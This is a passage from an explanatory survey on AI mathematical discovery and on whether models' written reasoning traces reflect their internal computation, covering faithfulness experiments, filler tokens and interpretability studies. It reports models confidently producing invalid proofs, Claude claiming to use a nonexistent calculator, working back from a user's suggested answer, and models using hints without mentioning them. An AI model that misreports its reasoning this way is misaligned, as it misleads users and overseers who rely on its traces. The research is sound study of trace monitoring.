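If Anthropic's statement is accurate, the record establishes that the AI worked autonomously. "No human input" means that no expert supplied the decisive hint, so it supports a claim about capability better than a vivid account of the search would. The page also carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". If people do not yet understand the whole argument, they cannot easily judge whether the AI found it in a way that a mathematician might.

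Models from two companies refuted the hypothesis within weeks of each other, which suggests that models could find the necessary ideas once they had become good enough. The two models may still have reasoned differently, since mathematicians have often made the same discovery independently using different methods. Nobody outside the companies can compare the reasoning traces to find out.

### Working with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis

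Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a four-page note, exactly six months after OpenAI's unit distance announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. Unlike the record for 3-SAT, the note describes a collaboration, and it divides the credit at a particular point in the argument.

The proof derives from a method that Stepanov used for a similar problem about curves over finite number systems. The method is to build a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every point to be counted. For example, (*x* − 2)³ has a zero at 2 that is repeated three times. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated at least *M* times at each of *N* points, *N* is at most *D*/*M*, so for a given *D*, a larger *M* gives a tighter limit on *N*.

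Repetition of this kind has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge says he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. There they considered chains of theta lifts, which carry information from one group of symmetries to another. Each link would imitate one repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of length √*X* for a sum over numbers up to *X*, or a thousand links when *X* is a million. Alpöge writes that this line will make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also says there were tens of such moments and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

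In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied the early hints and Claude supplied later ones. Alpöge's account is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model could do together, and weaker evidence of what Claude could have done with the problem statement alone. It also shows how much the starting point mattered, since his timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had just released and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November.

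Like Poincaré's memoir, the note describes the moment that a participant later considered decisive. It does not describe which approaches failed during those six weeks, or how many of Claude's suggestions Alpöge rejected. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he can hardly explain how Claude found them.

The Lean code is enormous but contains no comments. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he decided not to publish it. Better records may exist, because people work with Claude largely in writing. If Anthropic or Alpöge kept the conversations, someone could still compare his account with them.

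Alpöge works for Anthropic and released the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut. He says the cynical interpretation of the timing is false. Computers have checked the proof, but the account of its discovery depends on his word.

### The attempts that stay private

Wood points out that the unit distance result "does not show us all the times" AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She adds that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. An experiment from early 2026 supports her. According to The Sociable, the First Proof team gave its first ten research problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review.

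Selective publication affects claims about how models reason as well as how often they succeed. In a hypothetical example, 10 of a model's 100 attempts at open problems succeed. In 9 of those 10, the trace shows the model exploring widely, making an optimistic assumption, and then working methodically. If 81 of the 90 failed traces show the same pattern, the success rate is 10% both with the pattern (9 of 90) and without it (1 of 10), so the pattern doesn't help predict success. A reader who sees only the 10 successes might still conclude that the pattern explains them.

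OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in its October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9%, or about 6% if only full solutions count. To its credit, OpenAI made the total public, but the ten summaries all come from problems on which it published results. It is therefore unknown whether the model's failed attempts also contain phrases like "Suppose optimistically that", followed by pages of methodical work that produced no solution.

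Anthropic's account of a smaller result, a new lower bound concerning the zeta function, says a little more about failed attempts. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

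The 650 failures make this account more informative than most, and they make the process look less like one person's work. A mathematician might try a few dozen ideas on a problem and remember the promising ones. The second session is more like the work of a research group, although no group gets through so many ideas in a day and a half. Readers cannot tell from the total whether the 650 ideas were really different, or whether the successful attempt grew out of any of them. Anthropic also published an appendix in which Claude explains how it reached the result, but that explanation was also written afterward.

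Some tests are designed to show failures as well as successes. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran a model on all ten First Proof problems in February 2026 and shared its attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 important Erdős problems that were still open that August. Bloom chose the problems, and each AI system has a fixed budget to prove or disprove them in Lean. A system that solves five has failed on the other 63, so outsiders can interpret its success rate. To learn how the successful attempts differed from the failed ones, they would also need the raw traces of both.

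## Experiments that change or remove the written steps

Researchers have tested whether the written steps contribute to the answer by cutting traces short, planting errors in them, replacing them with dots, and training models on traces from other problems. The results seem contradictory, but the theory of what a language model can compute in one pass explains some of the disagreement.

### What writing adds to a fixed number of layers

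Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer can process all the tokens at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. A single pass can therefore do many computations in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. When the model writes an intermediate result, that result is fed back in at the bottom of the stack, so the model can use all its layers for the next step.

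Repeated squaring shows the difference. Start with 3, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by 101, and repeat:

3 → 9 → 81 → 97 → 16 → 54

After *n* squarings the result is 3 to the power 2ⁿ, modulo 101, and each result depends on the one before. When the modulus is very large and its factors are secret, cryptographers know of no method much faster than repeated squaring, even with many computers. If a model needed one layer per squaring, a model with 60 layers could do at most 60 squarings in one pass. A model that writes down each remainder only has to do the next squaring.

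Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task with prime moduli below 1,000. The models had difficulty learning it without written steps, but with them a single layer was enough. On another task, combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing. Some of these models received the intermediate results during training but could not write them down before answering. They still did worse than the models that wrote out the steps, so the benefit did not come only from the extra information in the training data.

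The same limit applies to more familiar mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and sets of linear equations, using remainders modulo a prime instead of ordinary numbers. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve these problems directly at every length unless it becomes impractically large. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as computer scientists widely believe. But a five-layer transformer of fixed size can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out one operation at a time.

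The number of written steps also affects which problems a transformer can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length, or roughly ten steps for 1,000 tokens, adds little. With a number proportional to the length itself, a transformer gains the ability to follow any process that moves between a fixed set of states. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

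These theorems establish that on a long enough chain of dependent steps, a model has to put intermediate results somewhere in its text. The text doesn't have to read like human reasoning, and for repeated squaring a bare list of remainders would do. The theorems describe what some transformer could compute, and training may not find that transformer. They also concern problems that grow without limit, while the dependent steps in a particular competition problem may fit into one pass. In practice, though, the limit can appear early. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an older test of Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote programs directly. Its success rate fell by a factor of two to three with every operation added to a chain, so five more operations would reduce it at least thirtyfold.

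### Cutting the text short and planting errors

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments that later researchers have most often copied. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model, which predated reasoning models, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged only about four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In a second experiment, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there.

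In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. It was clearly using its written working, because when the researchers changed the 24% there to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67%.

On other questions the model hardly used the text. To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the text they kept, and measured the area above the curve. This area is 0 if the interventions never change the answer, and a larger area means the answer depends more on the text.

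| Task | Accuracy without working | Accuracy with working | Score when cut short | Score with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three easiest tasks. A written explanation adds little when the model can already answer a science question without it. The logic questions are a partial exception, because the text often changed the answer without making it more accurate.

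Larger models also relied less on the chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing one more often than the model with 175 billion did. On addition problems, reliance fell as the sums got easier or the models got bigger. If that trend continued, a stronger model's chain of thought on a given problem would be worse evidence of how it got the answer, though stronger models can also attempt problems for which they need the written steps.

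More recent experiments in other areas are consistent with this. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied the tests in many languages and found that, on knowledge questions, planted mistakes had more effect in languages with less training text, where models tend to be weaker. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) found that two audio models changed their answers much more often when researchers truncated or corrupted the reasoning than when they paraphrased it, which hardly ever changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues had also found that paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy. This counts against the idea that the benefit comes from information hidden in the choice of words.

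Planted errors are harder to interpret in reasoning models, which often correct themselves. Suppose a researcher changes 1 × 45 to 1 × 44 in a list of factor pairs, and the model writes "wait, that should be 45" and answers correctly. Because the answer has not changed, the text would be classed as unimportant under this test, even though the model responded to the faulty line. Kou and colleagues found that one model wrote "wait" after about three-quarters of planted arithmetic errors.

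### Dots in place of words

A chain of thought might help only because its extra tokens let the model do more computation. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots, and accuracy did not improve. But their model had not been trained to use dots this way.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to answer more accurately by writing dots first. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, to decide whether a list contains three entries whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 14, 38 and 68 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and their second digits to 20. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, the model scored 66% when it answered at once, which is close to chance, and 100% when it wrote dots first.

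The dots work because this problem divides into independent parts. The model can use each dot to add one pair of entries, and a later layer can check all the pairs at once for a third entry that completes the sum. Dots could not help in the same way with a long repeated squaring, where each step needs the remainder from the previous one. A dot is the same token whatever the model computed before writing it, so it does not carry that remainder back to the first layer. Written results can therefore add sequential steps as well as the parallel computation that filler tokens provide.

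The tiny model learned this only from particular training examples. Half contained dots, and the other half contained written sums of pairs, none of which depended on another. When trained on dots alone, the model did no better than without them. It also failed to learn when each step in the written examples was chosen based on the result of the previous one, as people usually do.

Larger models have since picked up the ability without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 short chains of equations. For example, a question might give *a* = 51 and *b* = 2*a* − 21, and ask for 3*b* − 79. With filler between the question and the answer, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. When the task was to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten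 and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. The researchers also took measurements inside the models and found intermediate values at the filler positions, so these models were doing arithmetic that a reader of the text could not see.

On competition mathematics, though, filler helps much less than written reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately, 51% when the prompt first counted to 300, and 91% when it could write out its reasoning. Counting thus gave about an eighth of the benefit of written reasoning, and repeating the problem five times worked as well as counting.

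The 45% is also remarkable. With the problem repeated but no working, Claude correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but it got the number of three-digit palindromes divisible by 11 wrong (there are 8). A reader who saw a page of sensible working on the octopus problem could not tell that the model did not need it. Greenblatt had to avoid better-known problems because Claude scored 80–90% without working on past AIME papers and similar collections. Its success there was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which strongly suggests that it had memorized the answers.

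### Training on the wrong working

In the maze experiments by Kambhampati's group, including *Beyond Semantics*, models trained on traces from other mazes did not lose accuracy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with school mathematics. Its problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in each manatee. All the arithmetic is modulo 23. Because the program specifies which quantities each step should use, it can check a whole trace automatically.

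The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. Some models learned from correct traces and others from traces swapped between problems. For a third group, the researchers scrambled only the words at the beginning of each trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
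|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None, answer only | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the problems correctly, even though every trace it wrote was about a different problem. A model trained without traces did slightly better, so the swapped traces did not help. Most of the swapped-trace model's correct answers were on short problems, which it could solve directly. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy fell to 20%, compared with about 15% for always answering zero.

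Scrambled traces did help. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote nothing, even though the checker rejected every scrambled trace. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the later sentences were in order, so a trace that fails as a proof can still contain most of what the model needs. The result therefore doesn't show that the meaning of the text is irrelevant.

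Even the model trained only on correct traces did not always produce them. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 20 operations the share was 7.5%, and at 23 it was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376 correct answers. About half of those 750 traces had no mistake in form or arithmetic, and the checker found their errors only by comparing them with the problem. Usually a step had used the wrong quantity.

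Some of these right answers were probably luck. At 23 operations, about 30% of all the invalid traces ended in the right answer, which is only twice the rate for always answering zero. The checker is also strict, because it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if its value happens to be right. The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% still matters to anyone reading traces, because a check on familiar problems would have suggested that this model's correct answers almost always had valid reasoning behind them, which was not true for harder problems.

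Puduppully and colleagues also questioned an apparent sign of planning. Models trained on iGSM usually calculate only the quantities they need, as a sensible person would, but they learned this partly from training traces that did the same. When the researchers trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems left out all the unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model. When they changed which quantity existing problems asked for, the ordinary model sometimes still calculated quantities needed only for the original question.

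### Difficulty and training explain most of the disagreement

Models could answer some problems without their written reasoning, including the easy science questions in 2023, the short manatee problems, and the old AIME papers that Claude had probably memorized. As the number of dependent steps grows, accuracy without useful text falls, and swapped or badly scrambled traces stop working. Whether a chain of thought matters therefore has to be tested on particular problems, because the same model may rely on its text for some but not others.

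How a model was trained also affects what these results show. A model trained on thousands of swapped or scrambled traces can learn to answer without relying on their usual meaning, and its success shows only that a transformer can learn to do this. An ordinary model that encounters a corrupted step has had no such training and has learned to continue from what it reads. Lanham and colleagues' algebra results are therefore better evidence about ordinary models than the maze results are.

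### Which sentences change the answer

Removing half a trace shows that something in it mattered without identifying which sentence. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to test individual sentences. They removed one sentence from a trace, let the model write a different one and continue to an answer, and repeated this many times. They compared these answers with those the model gave when it kept the original sentence.

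The invented trace on *n*² + 45 contains the sentence "Wait, I have no reason to stop at 10." If 90 of 100 continuations end in the right answer when that sentence stays, but only 40 of 100 do when the model writes something else there, the sentence made a large difference. If 88 of the second group also end in the right answer, the model would have found the larger solution anyway.

In the models that Bogdan and colleagues studied, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation. This fits Schoenfeld's emphasis on monitoring. The models may still have relied on their calculations, because resampling measures how hard a sentence is to replace. If someone deletes "*n* = 22", the model will probably work out 22 again in the next line, so resampling will find little effect even if the rest of the trace depends on that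 number.

Researchers can also add text to a model's reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) interrupted the traces of three open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 AIME and inserted a complete correct solution, worded as the model's own reasoning. The models often kept going and questioned the solution, and in some cases ended with a wrong answer, although the researchers had expected them to adopt the solution and stop. In one trace, the model accepted the correct answer, 315, nearly 3,000 tokens later, and gave the time available as a reason.

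A mathematician could reasonably check a solution that appeared out of nowhere, so the fault is in discarding a correct solution for a wrong answer, not in continuing to reason. The study was small, reports no overall rate for such failures, and used models much weaker than those of 2026. But it shows that a correct argument in the trace does not always determine the answer, even when the text that follows discusses it.

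### Apparent moments of insight

DeepSeek's "aha moment" made many people think that reasoning models have sudden insights. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments in more than a million traces. They trained three small models with the type of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had used, and saved copies at regular intervals. GPT-4o then marked the traces in which the model dropped one strategy for another, and its labels agreed well with people's (κ = 0.79). The mathematics problems gave these results:

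| Model | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Changes of strategy were rare, and traces that contained them were much less likely to be correct. "Aha" moments, which the researchers defined more strictly, were even rarer. To meet that definition, earlier versions of the model had to have failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, and the current version had to do better when it changed strategy than it did on average.

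Problem difficulty explains part of the gap in accuracy. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared the smallest model's attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to 8. But this comparison cannot show that changing strategy does harm, because a model usually changes strategy because something has gone wrong. Suppose an attempt that has gone wrong would succeed 5% of the time if the model carried on, and 14% of the time if it changed strategy. Changing strategy would nearly triple the chance of success, but these attempts would still succeed less often than those that went smoothly from the start.

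This also makes the result compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that corrected steps are more often valid than the steps they replace, since a correction can improve a line of working without making the whole attempt succeed. A better test of insight would resample from just before the "wait", with and without a change of strategy, as Bogdan and colleagues did for single sentences.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro came closer to such a test when they forced the model to reconsider. After each attempt, they queried it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 51,000 wrong answers became right, and about 24,000 right answers became wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain. So reconsidering can help, even though the models seldom did it usefully on their own. The extra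 working may have been responsible, rather than the word "wait".

The conclusion that such changes are symptoms of instability is plausible for these models, but it may not hold for stronger ones. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. The detector could find only changes that the model put into words, but a model could also change its approach without saying so, as people do.

### A habit that prepares a model to learn

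The best evidence that a human-like habit can improve capability comes from a training experiment. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models of similar size on Countdown, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Countdown is a number game like the Game of 24, but with a target that changes each round. The Qwen model improved far more. Before this training, it already often checked its results and backtracked, while the Llama model rarely did.

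The researchers then showed the Llama model examples of verification, backtracking and similar habits before its reinforcement learning began. During that training, it improved about as much as the Qwen model. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, so the model must have benefited from the pattern of the reasoning rather than from correct solutions. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders did not help.

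Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model always stops at its first result, none of its attempts will show that trying again pays off. Once it sometimes checks and starts over, the attempts that succeed this way earn rewards and training makes the habit more common. The possible gain is easy to calculate. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the model can recognise a correct result, its chance of success within *k* independent tries is

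1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.1, one try succeeds 10% of the time and five tries succeed 41% of the time.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between checking and correct answers, because the researchers changed the habit and then observed what the model learned. It supports a link between capability and structural resemblance to mathematicians' reasoning, at least for small models on a game where checking an answer takes a line of arithmetic. The wording matters much less, since most of Kou and colleagues' models improved without the word "wait".

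The benefit also depends on how accurate the checks are. If the model wrongly rejects half of its correct results, five tries succeed about 23% of the time instead of 41%. The models that abandoned a correct AIME solution after further reasoning routinely reconsidered their work, but could not reliably determine when to stop.

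## Computation inside the model compared with the steps it writes

Deleting or changing a sentence in a model's written reasoning can show that the answer depended on it, but not what the model computes between one token and the next. Researchers who have the model's parameters can measure that computation more directly by recording every number the model produces while answering. Some of these measurements contradict what the model writes about how it reached its answer.

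### Probes and circuit tracing

While a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that predicts some fact from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. Li, Fan and colleagues used the same formula to predict correct answers from labelled traces.

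To test whether a model represents the fact that a number in a problem is odd, researchers could record its activations on many problems, fit the probe's weights on some of the recordings, and test the probe on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. A probe with many adjustable parts might also compute the answer from a copy of the problem in the activations. Careful researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained model, where it should do much worse.

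Circuit tracing tries to identify the computation a model uses to reach an answer. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic's methods paper *Circuit Tracing* describes a second network that imitates parts of the model using "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. Researchers then graph how the features influenced one another in producing a particular answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they check it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

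In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. Even a good graph leaves out most of what the model does, including why it attends to some earlier tokens and not others.

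### How Claude added 36 and 59

In one of the successes, Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths gave 95.

The rough estimate of 92 is off by 3, but it is still close enough to identify 95 as the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is always closest to the right one. The next closest, 85, is 7 away. The school method works in sequence, because the tens column can't be finished until you know whether to carry a 1 from the ones. Claude's two paths can run in parallel, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers.

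The last-digit path relies on something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature Claude used to add 36 and 59 was also active when it filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude was adding and not just recalling a familiar citation.

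Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines positions much like turns of a clock hand. On a dial that goes round once every ten numbers, 36 sits at six-tenths of a turn and 59 at nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5, the last digit of the sum, without using a table. The dial and the table might be different methods, or descriptions of similar computations at different levels of detail, but neither involves carrying.

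### Explanations after the answer, and working before it

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this longer conversation too and found the same two paths. Claude had described a correct method that it had not used. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted its parameters.

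Nisbett and Wilson's test is whether an explanation of one's own thinking is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 fails this test, because anyone who had been to school would have guessed the same.

But Claude wrote its explanation after it had answered 95, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. In a reasoning trace, the working comes before the answer. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those tokens would have been input to the computation of the tens digit, and Claude might have used them. The addition example is therefore strong evidence against trusting a model's later account of how it solved a problem, including the reconstructions that OpenAI published with some of its proofs, but much weaker evidence against trusting a raw trace.

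The same researchers traced three short pieces of working that did come before the answer. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it wrote. When the researchers suggested different wrong answers in the prompt, Claude did some second-guessing but always ended with the right answer.

The other two pieces of working involved the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not calculate. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In the other, a user said he had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude changed its working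 to fit, as a pupil may do after seeing the answer at the back of the book.

Written working can therefore misrepresent how the model reached its answer, even when the working comes first. In these examples, the working matched the model's computation only when Claude could carry out the step it wrote. That is encouraging for mathematics a model can do, but three hand-picked examples from a small model cannot show how often written working is accurate.

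Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside the model by asking each question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. For example, if hints changed the answers to 40 questions and 12 of those traces mentioned the hint, the rate would be 30%. A careful test also accounts for answers that would have changed by chance on a second attempt.

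Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied that a trace is more informative when the problem requires the model to write out its reasoning. This is a good objection because a model can copy a suggested answer with almost no computation and without writing anything. A hint that helps only after twenty lines of algebra is harder to use without writing out the steps. Still, the person who most needs to read a trace may not know whether the model had to write out its reasoning or had already picked up the answer elsewhere.

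### Plans that exist before the first line

Some of the decisions behind a written solution happen before the model starts writing. *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small model trained from scratch on iGSM, the artificial school problems about quantities that depend on one another. The model had no other training data, so it could not have seen the problems on the internet.

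Like other models trained on iGSM, the model rarely calculated a quantity it did not need. To find out when it chose which quantities to calculate, Ye and colleagues probed its activations after it had read the question but before it had written anything. Given the name of a quantity, the probe predicted whether the solution would need it. The probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations, the longest in the training data, and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. The same probe did much worse on an untrained network.

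The model's mistakes suggest that it used this information. When the researchers changed which quantity a problem asked for, the model sometimes calculated quantities it did not need. Of 332 such quantities in one set, the probe had classified 227 as necessary before the model began writing. In those cases the model was following a faulty plan, but a reader of the solution would have seen only an odd extra step.

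Ye and colleagues compare the model with people, who also work out what they need before they calculate, but usually on paper and backwards from the question. Unlike a sensible person, the model also worked out dependencies that the question didn't need. Suppose Ben has twice as many marbles as Cy, Ann has five more than Ben, Dee has three fewer than Ann, and the question is how many Ben has. Dee is irrelevant, but the model's activations also recorded dependencies like the one between Dee's marbles and Cy's. The model could work these out before it reached the question, although nothing in its training solutions required it to.

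Planning of this kind depends on how many layers a model has, because even a model that writes out its steps has to choose each one within a single pass. A 16-layer model solved longer problems than a 4-layer model twice its size, even though both wrote out their steps.

These findings come from a tiny model whose training solutions contained no wasted steps, and the researchers warn against applying them directly to large models. A model that learns only from perfect solutions has to know where to start, but a reasoning model learns from traces full of false starts, so it may plan less in advance. Some evidence of planning exists for a commercial model, though in poetry rather than mathematics. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active, and changing them changed how the line ended. Lindsey and colleagues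 found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

### Probes for right and wrong answers

Reliable signs of correctness inside a reasoning model would let developers stop it from writing more once it had the right answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) tests several ways to save effort by stopping early. One interrupts the model with a sentence announcing that it has suddenly found the answer, then checks what answer it gives. Another, ProbeConf, uses a small neural network trained on competition problems to predict from the model's activations whether an intermediate answer is correct. The paper also applies ProbeConf before any reasoning begins, to decide whether a problem needs a long trace. It treats this as a harder version of deciding when to stop, which makes sense because there is no working to assess yet.

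If such a probe predicts well, the model's activations contain information about correctness that may not appear in its text. A model could write "wait, let me check" after an answer that its activations already indicate is correct, and some models have then abandoned a correct solution. However, the probe may predict well only because it detects easy problems, on which most answers are right. A fairer test would be whether it can distinguish the same model's right and wrong answers to the same problem.

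More recent work has tested whether the information a probe finds affects the answer. Brauer and colleagues, who showed that large models can do arithmetic while writing meaningless filler, also moved the model's stored activations at the filler positions from one problem to another. In one of their problems, *a* = 51, *b* = 2*a* − 21, and the model has to find 3*b* − 79, which is 164. If *a* were 40, the answer would be 98. When activations are moved between two such problems, the model tends to give the answer to the problem they came from. The filler looked the same in both cases, so the difference must have been in the hidden computation.

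The tasks in this experiment were short and artificial. Nobody has published a comparable map of what a leading reasoning model computes during a long proof, and only the companies that own such models could make one.

### Mathematics with no written steps

Many models write out their reasoning even when asked not to, which makes it hard to measure how much they can do without writing. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models not to show any working under any circumstances. On school problems, the models still gave long answers a third of the time. To prevent this, the researchers wrote the start of each answer and let the model add no more than 16 tokens.

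When forced in this way, the 29 models got between 23% and 25% of the school problems right, depending on how the request was worded. Their figures for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, imply a similar score of about 24%, even though people find competition problems harder. When a model can't write out its steps, the number of steps in a row may matter more than how advanced the mathematics is. A school word problem often needs several consecutive calculations, while some competition problems have a short solution for anyone who knows the right fact. The models may also have seen some of the MATH-500 problems in training, since the problems are public.

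Qwen4-Max, a much stronger commercial model, depended less on its written steps. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy rose when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

| Problems | Compared with asking for the answer alone | Compared with forcing an immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 2.7 | 16.0 |

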